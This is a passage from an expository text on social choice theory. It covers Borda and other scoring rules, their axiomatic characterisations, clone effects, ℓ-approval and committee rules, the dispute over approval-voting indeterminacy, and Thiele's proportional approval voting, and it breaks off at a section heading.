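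No other scoring vector offers this protection when there are three or more candidates, as Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1976. The proof presented in Terzopoulou (2023) constructs a counterexample for any vector that gives second place too many points. Suppose the points are (2, 1.5, 0), three voters rank p > q > r, three rank r > q > p, and one ranks p > r > q. Candidate q loses to both rivals by 4 to 3, but wins with 9 points to 8 for p and 7.5 for r. The protection also fails when second place is worth too little. If three voters rank q > p > r, two rank p > r > q and two rank r > p > q, plurality elects q, who again loses both contests by 4 to 3. The closer a vector is to equal steps, the more voters such an example needs.

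### Young's four axioms

Young's theorem of 1975 characterises all scoring rules together. A year earlier he had singled out Borda with four axioms. Two are familiar from the 1975 theorem: consistency, and neutrality, which is the half of symmetry that concerns the candidates' names. The other two require the following of a social choice function:

- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
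- **Cancellation.** If every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

Borda is the only social choice function that satisfies all four. Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein proved a companion theorem in 1981 for rules that return a complete ranking. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) presents that version, in which faithfulness means that when there is only one voter, the collective ranking is that voter's ranking.

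Borda satisfies cancellation because it depends only on the pairwise votes. Plurality does not. If one voter ranks p > q > r and another ranks r > q > p, every pair ties 1–1, but plurality elects p and r and leaves out q. Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can satisfy cancellation, but they fail consistency.

The proof first shows that the winners depend only on the pairwise margins. Suppose profiles P and Q have the same margins, and let R contain the reverse of every ballot in P. Every pairwise contest is a tie in P and R together, and also in Q and R together, so by cancellation each of these combined profiles elects all the candidates. When all three profiles are combined, consistency implies that the winners are the winners in P, because Q and R together elect everyone. They are also the winners in Q, because P and R together elect everyone. So P and Q have the same winners.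 Young therefore did not need a separate axiom requiring equal treatment of voters, since the margins don't depend on who cast which ballot.

Suppose three voters' rankings form a cycle: p > q > r, q > r > p and r > p > q. Renaming p as q, q as r and r as p produces the same three ballots, so by neutrality all three candidates win. By consistency, adding such a group to any electorate leaves the winners unchanged. With three candidates, any table of margins splits into a part that comes from differences in Borda totals and a part that comes from cycles of this kind. Since the cycles don't affect the result, only the Borda totals can.

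For larger numbers of candidates, the argument requires linear algebra and graph theory. Bubboloni and Gori (2022) note in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* that scholars who tried to avoid these tools obtained weaker results. Bubboloni and Gori prove that only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation: electing the candidates with the highest Borda totals, electing those with the lowest, and declaring all candidates tied. Faithfulness excludes the last two.

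The same theorem covers approval ballots. Each candidate's score is the number of pairwise votes won minus the number lost. With ranked ballots, this score orders the candidates exactly as Borda does. With ballots that only separate approved candidates from the rest, it gives approval voting, or plurality if each voter approves exactly one candidate. Borda and approval voting, two of the single-winner rules in Grossi's exercise, are therefore the same rule applied to different ballots.

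### The same axioms for k candidates

Debord extended Young's theorem to committees in *An axiomatic characterization of Borda's k-choice function* (1992). The four axioms have the same names as Young's but apply to committees of size k. Neutrality requires that renaming the candidates renames the members of the winning committees accordingly. Consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters have any winning committees in common, exactly those committees win when the groups are combined. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter gets their top k candidates. Cancellation requires that all committees of size k tie when every head-to-head contest between candidates is a tie. k-Borda is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, which reduce to Young's when k = 1.

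When Skowron and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, Debord's was the only unconditional characterisation of a particular committee rule they knew of. Gassi and Steffen cite it as the model for their work on plurality, but a whole class of rules satisfies their restated axioms, while only one rule satisfies Debord's.

The main reason is cancellation, which is a much stronger requirement for committees than for single winners. Suppose one voter ranks p > q > r > s, another ranks s > r > q > p, and there are two seats. Every pair of candidates ties, so cancellation makes all six committees tie. But {p, s} includes both voters' favourites, while {q, r} includes neither. Borda Chamberlin–Courant, which counts only each voter's highest-ranked committee member, gives {p, s} 6 points and {q, r} 4, so it violates cancellation. With one seat, the axiom discards opposing votes that seem to balance,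 but with several seats it also discards information about which voters support which candidates, which is needed to choose a representative committee. Debord's theorem is therefore a good argument for k-Borda when the goal is to elect the best individuals, but a poor one when the goal is to elect a representative body.

Even the protection against Condorcet losers weakens as seats are added. If three voters rank q > p > r and four rank p > r > q, candidate q loses to both others by 4 to 3. The Borda totals are 11 for p, 6 for q and 4 for r, so k-Borda elects p and q when there are two seats. *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections* (Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi, 2019) compares five committee rules and finds that, in its model, such cases are less common under k-Borda than under its competitors.

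The Borda mean rule also extends Borda, but without fixing the number of seats. It selects every candidate with an above-average total, which in the running election means a, b and x. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2018) characterises the rule by keeping neutrality, consistency and faithfulness and replacing cancellation with a different axiom.

### The majority objection

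The oldest complaint against Borda is that it can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first. Borda's memoir works out how large a majority must be to rule this out. Suppose y of the n voters rank a first. In the worst case for a, all of them rank b second, while everybody else ranks b first and a last. Then a gets (m−1)y points and b gets (m−1)(n−y) + (m−2)y, so a is sure to win only if

y > n(m−1)/m.

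With two candidates, a bare majority of first-place votes guarantees a win under Borda's rule. With three, it takes more than two thirds of the voters, and with five, more than four fifths, or 11 of the 13 voters in the running example. When there are at least as many candidates as voters, only unanimity guarantees a win. Borda called this result extraordinary and suggested that it might justify a northern nation's practice of requiring unanimity to elect its kings.

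With three or more candidates, no scoring vector can guarantee both that a candidate with a majority of first places wins and that a Condorcet loser does not. Gassi and Steffen point out that plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a candidate with a majority of first places. However, plurality can elect a Condorcet loser.

Borda's defenders mostly reply that a majority is only part of the information in the ballots. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example in which 45 per cent of voters rank p > r > q and 55 per cent rank q > p > r. For every 100 voters, p has 145 points, q has 110 and r has 45, so p wins even though a majority ranks q first. If the first group instead ranks p > q > r, q wins by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed their order of p and q. This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant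 alternatives, which requires the collective order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two.

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict, because the position of r is evidence of how strongly voters feel. Suppose a voter values three candidates at 10, 6 and 0, and an observer has no idea which candidate has which value. If the voter ranks r between p and q, the gap between p and q is 10. If r is above both, the gap is 6, and if r is below both, it is 4. For any set of values, the gap is larger on average when r is between p and q, provided the observer has no prior reason to treat the candidates differently.

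Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's condition so that the collective order of two candidates may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. Among continuous rules that rank all the candidates, only Borda satisfies this weaker condition together with several others that nearly all familiar rules meet.

This reasoning explains why b wins the running example. Each of a's seven supporters places one candidate between a and b, so a leads by two points on each of their ballots, or 14 in total. The six voters who prefer b place three candidates in between, so b leads by four points on each of theirs, or 24 in total. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, show that every Borda comparison can be broken down this way into the number of voters who prefer each candidate and the number of candidates they place in between. When two candidates are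 adjacent on every ballot, Borda and majority rule rank them the same way.

Another defence of Borda appeals to consistency. Let three voters rank p > q > r and two rank q > p > r, so that p has a majority. Then add six voters, two each with the rankings q > p > r, p > r > q and r > q > p. These six treat the candidates symmetrically, so it is hard to see why they should affect the result. But in the combined electorate q beats p by 6 to 5 and r by 7 to 4, so q is now the Condorcet winner. Borda adds six points to each total and still elects p. Examples like this weaken the case for treating a narrow Condorcet victory as decisive. They are a weaker answer to an outright majority whose favourite loses, since those voters may not accept that their ranks measure how strongly they feel.

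In 1958 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proposed a compromise that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the running election, Black's rule elects a. Barberà and Bossert offer what they believe is its first axiomatic characterisation. The rule is not consistent, as the 11 voters above illustrate. The first five elect p and the other six produce a three-way tie that includes p, but all 11 together elect q.

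### Added candidates and clones

Maskin also defends Borda against the charge that minor candidates can spoil an election. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first places that Kasich would otherwise receive, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. Borda elects Kasich by 135 points to Trump's 115 for every 100 voters. If Rubio's supporters move him to last place, Kasich wins by 160 to 140, which is the same 20-point lead.

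That defence covers candidates who enter at the top of some ballots, but Borda is much more vulnerable to candidates who enter in the middle. Clones are candidates so similar that no voter ranks an outsider between them. Suppose two clones of a join the running election, directly below a on every ballot. Candidate a gains two points from each of the 13 voters and rises to 54, while b gains two points from only six voters and rises to 50. Nobody else exceeds 44. So a now wins, although every voter thinks the two newcomers are worse than a and no voter has reordered the original five.

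Nehring shows that enough inferior clones can overturn any majority short of unanimity. Suppose a share s of the voters prefers p to q, and p's supporters add t clones directly below p. Then p leads q by t + 1 points on their ballots and trails by one point on the others, so p beats q when s(t + 1) > 1 − s. If one voter in ten prefers p, nine clones are enough.

A defender could answer that each clone is evidence in p's favour, because p beats it by more than q does. Nehring allows that this may carry slight weight if the candidates are only labels. But if everyone can see that the clones are poor copies of p, they add no information. The intensity argument fails in the same case, because it relies on an observer who cannot tell the candidates apart beforehand. A ballot that places nine copies of p between p and q is weak evidence of how far apart p and q are.

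Nehring's remedy weights the pairwise votes by the rival's share of first places, so contests against a candidate nobody ranks first don't count. In the running election, only the contests against a and b would count, and a would win. The rule no longer responds to inferior clones, but unlike Borda, it can make the winning candidate lose when some voters move that candidate up, because the move also changes the weights.

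### Similar candidates on the same committee

Clones also matter when there are several seats, because they can be elected together. If two clones are adjacent on every ballot, each voter's points for them differ by one, so their totals differ by their head-to-head margin. If voters are evenly divided between the two, the totals are equal, and a k-Borda committee includes both or neither unless they tie for the last seat.

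If a clone of b is added to the original five candidates, directly below b on every ballot, the totals become 51 for b, 38 for the clone, 37 for x, 35 for a, 22 for y and 12 for z. With two seats, k-Borda now elects b and the clone instead of b and x. This is the right outcome for a shortlist, but it is harder to defend for a representative body, because the second member adds very little for the seven voters who rank a first.

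The harm is clearest when voters divide into camps. Suppose 18 voters support one party and 12 support another, each party nominates three candidates, and there are three seats. Every voter ranks their own party's candidates first, and each party's supporters split evenly among the possible orders of each party's candidates. Each majority candidate then gets 18 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 84 points, and each minority candidate gets 18 × 1 + 12 × 4 = 66. The majority wins all three seats, although each seat should represent ten voters and the minority has 12. If the parties had 16 and 14 supporters, the totals would be 78 and 72, and the majority would still win all three seats.

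The minority does better if all voters agree on the order within each party. With 18 and 12 supporters, the leading majority candidate gets 114 points, the leading minority candidate 96 and the second majority candidate 84, so the majority wins two seats and the minority one. But the majority party can win the minority's seat by nominating three more candidates, whom everybody ranks below its original three. Its third candidate then gets 144 points and the leading minority candidate 132, so the majority wins all three seats with the same 18 supporters.

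## The ℓ-approval vector and approval ballots

The Borda vector gives a different score to every place on a ballot, whereas the ℓ-approval vector only separates a voter's top ℓ candidates from the rest. The winner can therefore depend heavily on the choice of ℓ.

### One profile, three winners

With five candidates, ℓ can run from 1 (plurality) to 4 (the veto rule). The running election has these totals:

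| Candidate | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 4 | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| b | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 38 |
| x | 0 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 32 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

With the same 13 rankings, candidate a wins when ℓ is 1, x wins when ℓ is 2, and b wins when ℓ is 3. When ℓ is 4, b, x and y tie because no voter ranks any of them last.

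When ℓ increases by one, each candidate gains one point from every voter who ranks that candidate in the newly counted place. Candidate a never gains points, because the six voters who do not rank a first all rank it last. Candidate b gains seven points when ℓ increases from 2 to 3, because seven voters rank it third.

A small ℓ favours candidates whom many voters rank near the top, and a large ℓ favours those whom few voters rank near the bottom. Both extremes lose a lot of information. Plurality ignores that six voters rank a last, and the veto rule gives b and y the same score, although 11 of the 13 voters prefer b to y.

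### Building every scoring vector from ℓ-approval

The sums in the last column are the Borda totals. This holds in every election, because a candidate in place i gets a point from the ℓ-approval vector whenever ℓ is at least i. Between 1 and m−1 there are m−i such values of ℓ, and m−i is also the number of Borda points for place i. With five candidates,

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 2, 1, 0).

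For x, the four totals are 0 + 8 + 11 + 13 = 32.

Any other scoring vector is also a combination of ℓ-approval vectors, but with unequal coefficients. The coefficient of the ℓ-approval vector is the drop in score from place ℓ to place ℓ+1, which is never negative because a scoring vector never increases. A candidate in place i receives all the drops from place i down to the last place, m, and these add up to wᵢ − wₘ. Adding the constant wₘ to every candidate's score gives wᵢ and does not affect the order.

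The Formula 1 points show what the steps mean. The old vector, which began 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, has steps of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The 2003 replacement, which began 10, 8, 6, 5, has steps of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets of steps add up to 10, so the number of wins had four tenths of the weight under the old vector and two tenths under the new one.

Therefore, a candidate who wins for every ℓ wins under every scoring vector. Similarly, y has no more points than b in any column of the table, so no scoring vector puts y ahead of b.

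If a last place is worth nothing, a has 7w₁ points and b has 6w₁ + 7w₃, so b is ahead of a exactly when a third place is worth more than a seventh of a first place. Candidate x needs second places to count for nearly as much as first places. If third and lower places are worth nothing, x wins only when a second place is worth more than seven eighths of a first.

### SNTV, Bloc and a fixed ℓ

To fill k seats, a rule can elect the k candidates with the highest ℓ-approval totals. The designer still has to decide whether ℓ stays the same when k changes. SNTV always uses ℓ = 1, while Bloc sets ℓ equal to k. The running election gives the following committees:

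| Seats | SNTV (ℓ = 1) | Fixed ℓ = 2 | Bloc (ℓ = k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | x | a |
| 2 | a, b | a, x | a, x |
| 3 | a, b and one of x, y, z | a, b, x | a, b, x |
| 4 | a, b and two of x, y, z | a, b, x, z | a, b, x, y |

Bloc and the rule with a fixed ℓ of 2 are the same when there are two seats, but with one seat Bloc induces plurality and the fixed rule induces 2-approval.

Faliszewski and colleagues call a rule separable if it elects the k candidates with the highest totals under a vector that does not depend on k, and weakly separable if the vector may change with k. SNTV is separable, while Bloc is only weakly separable. A separable rule ranks the candidates the same way for every k, so an extra seat adds a member and, leaving ties aside, removes nobody. Under Bloc, an extra seat can remove a member. Suppose three voters rank p > q > r > s, two rank q > r > p > s and two rank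 r > q > s > p. For one seat, Bloc elects p, who has three first places. For two seats, it drops p and elects q and r, because q is in the top two on seven ballots, r on four and p on only three. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that separable rules are the only committee scoring rules under which an extra seat never removes a member.

SNTV and Bloc also treat minorities differently. Suppose three voters rank p > q > r, two rank r > p > q, and there are two seats to fill. Bloc elects p and q, who are in the top two on five and three ballots respectively. SNTV elects p and r, who have three and two first places. Gassi and Steffen describe a condition, due to Debord, which requires that if more than half of the voters have the same k candidates in their top k places, in any order, those k candidates form the committee. With one seat, this means that a candidate with a majority of first places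 must win, which plurality guarantees. Bloc meets the condition for every k, but SNTV does not. SNTV fails it in this example because it gives one of the two seats to two fifths of the voters, which is reasonable for a representative body.

SNTV can do this because each voter gives a point only to their first choice. At most one committee member can score on any ballot, so adding up the points for all the members gives the same total as counting only each voter's best-placed member. Faliszewski and colleagues show that SNTV is the only non-trivial committee scoring rule that fits both descriptions. In the running election, SNTV elects a and b, so every voter's first choice has a seat. Bloc elects a and x, so the six voters who rank b first get only their second or third choice.

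### When voters choose their own ℓ

Under approval voting, each voter decides how many candidates to name. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) treats it as several scoring rules operating at once, with the ℓ-approval vector applied to each ballot that names ℓ candidates. A voter's ranking does not determine how many candidates they name, so approval voting is not a function of the rankings and cannot be one of the ℓ-approval rules.

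The running election shows how much freedom this leaves. Assume that each voter approves everybody from the top of their ranking down to some place, and that nobody approves all five candidates. If all the voters approve only their first choice, a wins by 7 to 6. But the voters could also draw their lines as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a > x > b > y > z | a, x, b, y |
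| 3 | b > x > y > z > a | b, x, y |
| 2 | a > y > b > x > z | a, y |
| 3 | b > z > x > y > a | b, z, x, y |

All 13 voters now approve y, while b and x have 11 approvals each, a has 7 and z has 3. So approval voting can elect y outright, which no scoring vector can do with these rankings.

Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give an exact test of whether a candidate c can win. The best case for c is that voters who rank c last approve only their first choice, while all the others approve everybody down to c and stop there. Compare c with a rival d in this case. Voters who prefer c to d approve c but not d. Those who rank d first and c last approve d but not c. All remaining voters approve both or neither. Candidate c therefore loses to d, however the voters draw their lines, exactly when

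(voters who rank d first and c last) > (voters who prefer c to d).

In the running election, four of the five candidates can win. The fifth, z, cannot, because seven voters rank a first and z last and only six prefer z to a.

Any winner under a scoring vector passes the test, so it is also a possible winner under approval voting. Suppose c fails the test against d. Each voter who ranks d first and c last gives d a lead of w₁ − wₘ over c, the largest possible from one ballot. Fewer voters prefer c to d, and none of them can give c a larger lead, so d outscores c and c cannot win. A Condorcet winner also passes, because more than half of the voters prefer that candidate to each rival.

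Letting voters approve different numbers of candidates can therefore elect a Condorcet winner that no fixed ℓ elects. Brams and Sanver give an example with 17 voters, here with the candidates renamed: six rank p > q > r, four rank q > p > r, four rank q > r > p and three rank r > p > q. Candidate p beats q by 9 to 8 and r by 10 to 7. But q leads p by 8 to 6 when ℓ is 1 and by 14 to 13 when ℓ is 2, so q also leads p under every scoring vector. Approval voting elects p if, for example, the four voters who rank p between q and r approve both q and p, the three who rank r first approve r and p, and everybody else approves only their first choice. Then p has 13 approvals, q has 8 and r has 3, but the rankings alone do not determine how many candidates each voter will approve.

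### The dispute over indeterminacy

This freedom led to a sharp dispute. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) argued that this freedom disqualifies approval voting as a reform of plurality. In their opening example, with the candidates renamed, six voters rank p > r > q, five rank q > r > p and four rank r > q > p. Plurality elects p with six votes, although nine of the 15 voters rank p last. Borda elects r.

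Under approval voting, p always has six approvals in this example, since no other voter can approve p without approving every candidate. Candidate q has between five and nine, and r has between four and 15. All three candidates can win, but the order p > r > q is impossible, because r would need more than q's minimum of five approvals and fewer than p's six. Saari and Van Newenhizen's claim that every outcome is possible is therefore slightly too strong. Doubling each group of voters makes this order possible, because p then has 12 approvals, q can have 10 and r can have 11.

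Their main theorem is much more general, covering every method that lets voters choose between two or more scoring vectors that differ by more than a constant. One such method is cumulative voting, in which voters may divide several votes among candidates or give them all to one. The theorem states that with three or more candidates, some profile of rankings can produce any strict order of the candidates, depending only on which vectors the voters choose.

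For approval voting, we can see why with six voters, one for each ranking of three candidates. If they all approve only their first choice, the candidates tie with two approvals each. Each candidate is also the second choice of two voters, and each of those voters can approve that candidate too without changing the other totals. We can therefore give any candidate two more approvals, either of the others one more, and the last none. Saari and Van Newenhizen's general proof similarly starts from a complete tie and shows that small changes in the voters' choices can move the totals in every direction.

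The problem can arise even when voters largely agree, not only in a complete tie. Saari and Van Newenhizen construct profiles in which the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order and plurality produces the same order, yet approval voting can produce any order. This conclusion survives small changes in the share of voters with each ranking. Saari and Van Newenhizen infer that a Condorcet winner could win an approval election "only by accident".

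In *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988), Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied that what Saari and Van Newenhizen call indeterminacy is a virtue, because two voters with the same ranking may feel very differently about their second choice and approval ballots let them show it. They also cited data from a then-recent election as evidence that Borda, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters. This vulnerability is a reason to doubt Borda, but it does not answer the theorem.

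Brams and Sanver later argued that a ranking leaves out where a voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates, and that this judgement should take precedence over electing a Condorcet or Borda winner. They accept that approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser, but argue that this may be the right result if the majority cannot agree on anybody else. They add that a unique Condorcet winner is the only candidate whose victory no group of voters can profitably overturn by changing where they draw the line.

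The theorem is correct, but the word "indeterminate" makes it sound more damaging than it is. Approval voting determines a result from approval ballots, just as Borda does from rankings. Borda is equally indeterminate given only approval ballots, because they do not show how a voter orders the approved candidates. The theorem shows that approval voting relies on information that rankings do not contain. This is a strong objection if voters draw the line between approved and unapproved candidates more or less arbitrarily rather than by real judgement, but a theorem about rankings cannot settle whether they do.

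If we know the voters' rankings but have no idea how many candidates each voter approves, the best forecast of the approval totals is proportional to the Borda totals. Suppose each voter is equally likely to approve their top one, two, three or four of the five candidates. A candidate's expected number of approvals is then the average of the four ℓ-approval totals, which is the Borda total divided by four. In the running election, this is 9.5 for b, 8 for x, 7 for a, 5 for y and 3 for z.

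### Fishburn's axioms

Peter Fishburn, one of the leading advocates of approval voting, took approval ballots as given and asked which rule should count them. He adapted the axioms that Young had used for Borda. Consistency is unchanged, and the other axioms take the following form for approval ballots:

- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, all the candidates on that voter's ballot win.
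- **Cancellation.** If all the candidates have the same number of approvals, they all win.
- **Disjoint equality.** If there are two voters and no candidate is on both ballots, all the candidates whom either voter names win.

Disjoint equality prevents a short ballot from counting for more than a long one. If one voter approves only p and another approves q and r, all three must tie. Satisfaction approval voting, which splits each voter's point among the candidates they approve, elects p alone. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) characterises a family of rules that give each approved candidate fewer points on a longer ballot, and an opposite family that gives each more.

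Brandl and Peters' *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* gives eight characterisations of approval voting, all of which include consistency. It derives them from the basic theorem that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies consistency, faithfulness and disjoint equality. A four-step proof uses neutral groups of voters, which are groups in which all the candidates win. By consistency, adding a neutral group to an electorate or removing one from it never changes the winners.

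1. Two voters are neutral if each candidate is on exactly one of their ballots. This follows directly from disjoint equality.
2. Three voters are also neutral if their ballots A, B and C divide the candidates among them. To see this, add a fourth voter who approves everybody in A and B. This voter and the one with ballot C form a neutral pair, so the winners are those of the remaining two voters, namely everybody in A and B. By consistency, if the original three voters elect anybody in A or B, they must elect everybody in A and B. The same holds for A and C, and for B and C. Somebody has to win, so everybody does.
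3. If two ballots A and B have no name in common, replacing them with one ballot that combines their names does not change the result. Let C contain all the other candidates. Add the combined ballot and C, which are a neutral pair. Then remove A, B and C, which are neutral by the second step. Only the combined ballot is left. If A and B already cover all the candidates, both versions are neutral and the replacement again makes no difference.
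4. By using the third step in reverse, we can split every ballot into ballots with one name each. The result therefore depends only on how many approvals each candidate has. Now build a new set of ballots with the same totals. The first names every candidate with at least one approval, the second names every candidate with at least two, and so on. By faithfulness, each ballot alone elects everybody on it. The last ballot names only the candidates with the most approvals, who are also on all the others, so by consistency they are the winners.

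For example, if p has three approvals, q has two and r has one, the new ballots are {p, q, r}, {p, q} and {p}, and only p is on all three. The earlier decomposition of scoring vectors into ℓ-approval vectors builds a list of numbers out of layers of ones in the same way.

Fishburn also proved a version for ballots of restricted length, using consistency, faithfulness, cancellation and neutrality (equal treatment of the candidates). Leach and Powers (2019), in *Majority rule on j-rich ballot spaces*, explain that these four axioms single out the rule that counts approvals even if every ballot must name exactly ℓ candidates. The axioms therefore characterize ℓ-approval as well as plurality and approval voting.

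Leach and Powers work out when neutrality is necessary. If voters may name any number of candidates, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation are enough without it. If voters must name exactly one of at least three candidates, a rule that is not neutral also satisfies those three axioms. It declares a tie if all the candidates have equal totals, and otherwise elects whichever leading candidate comes first in a fixed list. With four or more candidates, neutrality is also needed if every ballot must name exactly two candidates, or if voters may name either one or two. With at least three candidates, it is unnecessary for all other combinations of permitted ballot lengths, provided voters may choose any set of a permitted length.

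All these theorems start from ballots that divide the candidates into two classes. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* points out that most axiomatic studies assume this format before they ask how to count the votes, and the assumption is where the remaining disagreement lies. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022) objects that it is unclear what a voter means by approving a candidate. Suppose five voters grade two candidates as follows:

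| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| q | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If voters approve every candidate who is at least acceptable, p wins by 5 to 4. If they approve only those who are at least good, q wins by 3 to 2. The axioms require a rule to count the approvals in either case, but they do not specify which standard voters should use. An election organiser can reduce the ambiguity by defining approval on the ballot paper, although voters may still apply the definition differently.

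## Proportional approval voting

When approval ballots are used to fill one seat, the obvious winner is the candidate with the most approvals. But if several seats go to the most approved candidates, a large group of voters who all approve the same candidates can choose the whole committee. PAV also uses approval ballots, but it gives less weight to each additional committee member a voter approves.

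### Thiele's satisfaction functions

PAV began in a nineteenth-century argument about parliamentary elections in Scandinavia. Janson (2016), in *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods*, explains that once Swedish parties became organised, the block vote, or Bloc, tended to give all the seats to the largest party. One remedy was to have people vote for party lists, as the Belgian lawyer Victor D'Hondt proposed in 1878. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén wanted proportional results without lists, so that voters could still choose individual candidates from different parties, and he published a method in 1894. A year later the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele praised it and proposed another.

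Thiele assumed that a voter who sees j of their approved candidates elected feels a satisfaction f(j), and that the best committee is the one with the greatest total satisfaction. The function starts with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Thiele argued that the rest of it should depend on what the committee is for:

- In a governing body, every further member matters as much as the first, so f(j) = j. Thiele called this the strong method, and it is approval voting.
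- In a committee that investigates some issue, there is no point in having several people who think alike, so f(j) = 1 for every positive j. This is the weak method, now known as approval Chamberlin–Courant. It looks for the committee that gives as many voters as possible at least one approved member.
- In a body that represents society, f(j) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j. This is PAV, and its weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... are the harmonic weights.

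Forest Simmons rediscovered the third rule in 2001 and gave it its present name.

Nobody had measured whether a second representative adds half as much to a voter's satisfaction as the first, as the harmonic weights assume. According to Janson, Tenow, a Swedish critic writing soon after the 1911 elections, objected that Thiele had really judged his methods by their results, and that "satisfaction" was a fiction chosen to produce them. That seems right about the harmonic weights. The objection matters little if the results are good, but it means that the case for PAV has to rest on what the rule does rather than on voters' psychology.

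Thiele also saw that comparing every possible committee would be difficult in practice. With 30 candidates and ten seats, there are 30,045,015 committees, so he suggested two approximations, one that adds candidates one at a time and another that removes them one at a time. Sweden used the first to distribute seats within parties from 1909 to 1922.

### Party voters and D'Hondt's quotients

The effect of the harmonic weights is easiest to see when every voter approves all the candidates of one party and nobody else. A party with v voters and j seats then contributes v × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j) to the PAV score. If it wins another seat, each of its voters adds 1/(j+1) points, so the score rises by

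v/(j+1).

D'Hondt's method for party lists uses the same quotient. It awards seats one at a time, each to the party with the largest v/(j+1), where v is the party's number of votes and j is the number of seats it has already won.

Suppose three parties have 60, 30 and 10 voters, each party nominates six candidates, and there are six seats. The quotients are:

| Seat | Party with 60 voters | Party with 30 voters | Party with 10 voters |
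|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Third | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Sixth | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |

A party's contribution to the PAV score is the sum of the quotients for the seats it holds. With four seats, the largest party contributes 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 points. The quotients fall from top to bottom in every column, so the best committee's score is the sum of the six largest numbers in the table, which are 60, 30, 30, 20, 15 and 15. PAV therefore gives the parties four, two and no seats, for a score of 170. The next best division is five, one and none, which scores 167.

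With the weight 1/j, the last seat of a party with v voters and j seats adds v/j points, which is the party's number of voters per seat. A party with 60 voters and four seats and a party with 30 voters and two seats both have 15 voters per seat, so each party's last seat adds 15 points. If one party had more voters per seat than another, its last seat would add more points, and moving a seat to it might raise the total. Thiele stated the link with D'Hondt only for elections in which every party's exact share is a whole number of seats, but Janson notes that the proof covers all elections with separate party lists.

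Approval voting gives all six seats to the largest party, whose candidates have 60 approvals each, against 30 and 10 for candidates of the other two parties. The k-Borda result depends on how voters rank the parties they do not support. Suppose the largest party's voters rank the second party next, all other voters rank the largest party next, and the rankings within each party are balanced. With 18 candidates, a place in a voter's top six is worth 14.5 points on average, a place in the middle six 8.5, and a place in the bottom six 2.5. Each candidate of the largest party gets 60 × 14.5 + 40 × 8.5 = 1,210 points. Candidates of the second party get 970 each and those of the third get 370, so the largest party again wins all six seats.

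If the supporters of the two smaller parties rank each other's candidates above those of the largest party, the totals become 970, 1,030 and 550. k-Borda then gives all six seats to the second party, which has 30 per cent of the voters. The approval ballots do not change, so PAV still gives the parties four, two and zero seats.

In exact proportion, the parties would get 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 seats. PAV rounds the two larger shares up and the smallest down to zero. Janson points out that a Thiele method with weights w₁, w₂, ... divides seats between parties using the divisors 1/w₁, 1/w₂, ... in place of 1, 2, .... For example, Sainte-Laguë approval voting uses the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, ..., which correspond to another common method for party lists. Its six largest quotients are 60, 30, 20, 12, 10 and 10, so the parties get three, two and one seats.

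*Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2021) compares PAV with Sainte-Laguë approval voting in an election with four seats. One party has 30 voters, another has 19, and two other voters each approve a different candidate. PAV gives the largest party three seats and the second-largest one seat, which scores 74 points against 73.5 for two seats each. Sainte-Laguë approval voting gives them two each. Both results are roughly proportional, and the choice between them depends on which party should benefit from the rounding. PAV can still give a small party a seat. With ten seats and parties of 42, 28, 21 and 9 voters, it gives them four, three, two and one.

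PAV determines how many seats each party gets, but if a party's voters all submit the same ballot, its candidates tie and the winners must be drawn by lot. In the election with 60, 30 and 10 voters, a single supporter of the largest party could keep its leader out by not approving the leader. Voters outside the party can do the same by approving its weaker candidates, so that these finish ahead of the leader. Such tactics, known as decapitation, worried Swedish reformers around 1900 and led them to develop ranked-ballot versions of both Phragmén's and Thiele's methods.

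In Thiele's ranked version, each ballot counts only for its highest-ranked candidate who does not yet have a seat, and it counts as 1/j of a vote if that candidate is ranked jth. With one seat, only first places count, so the rule induces plurality. City and county councils in Sweden later adopted this version for their internal elections.

### Ballots that overlap

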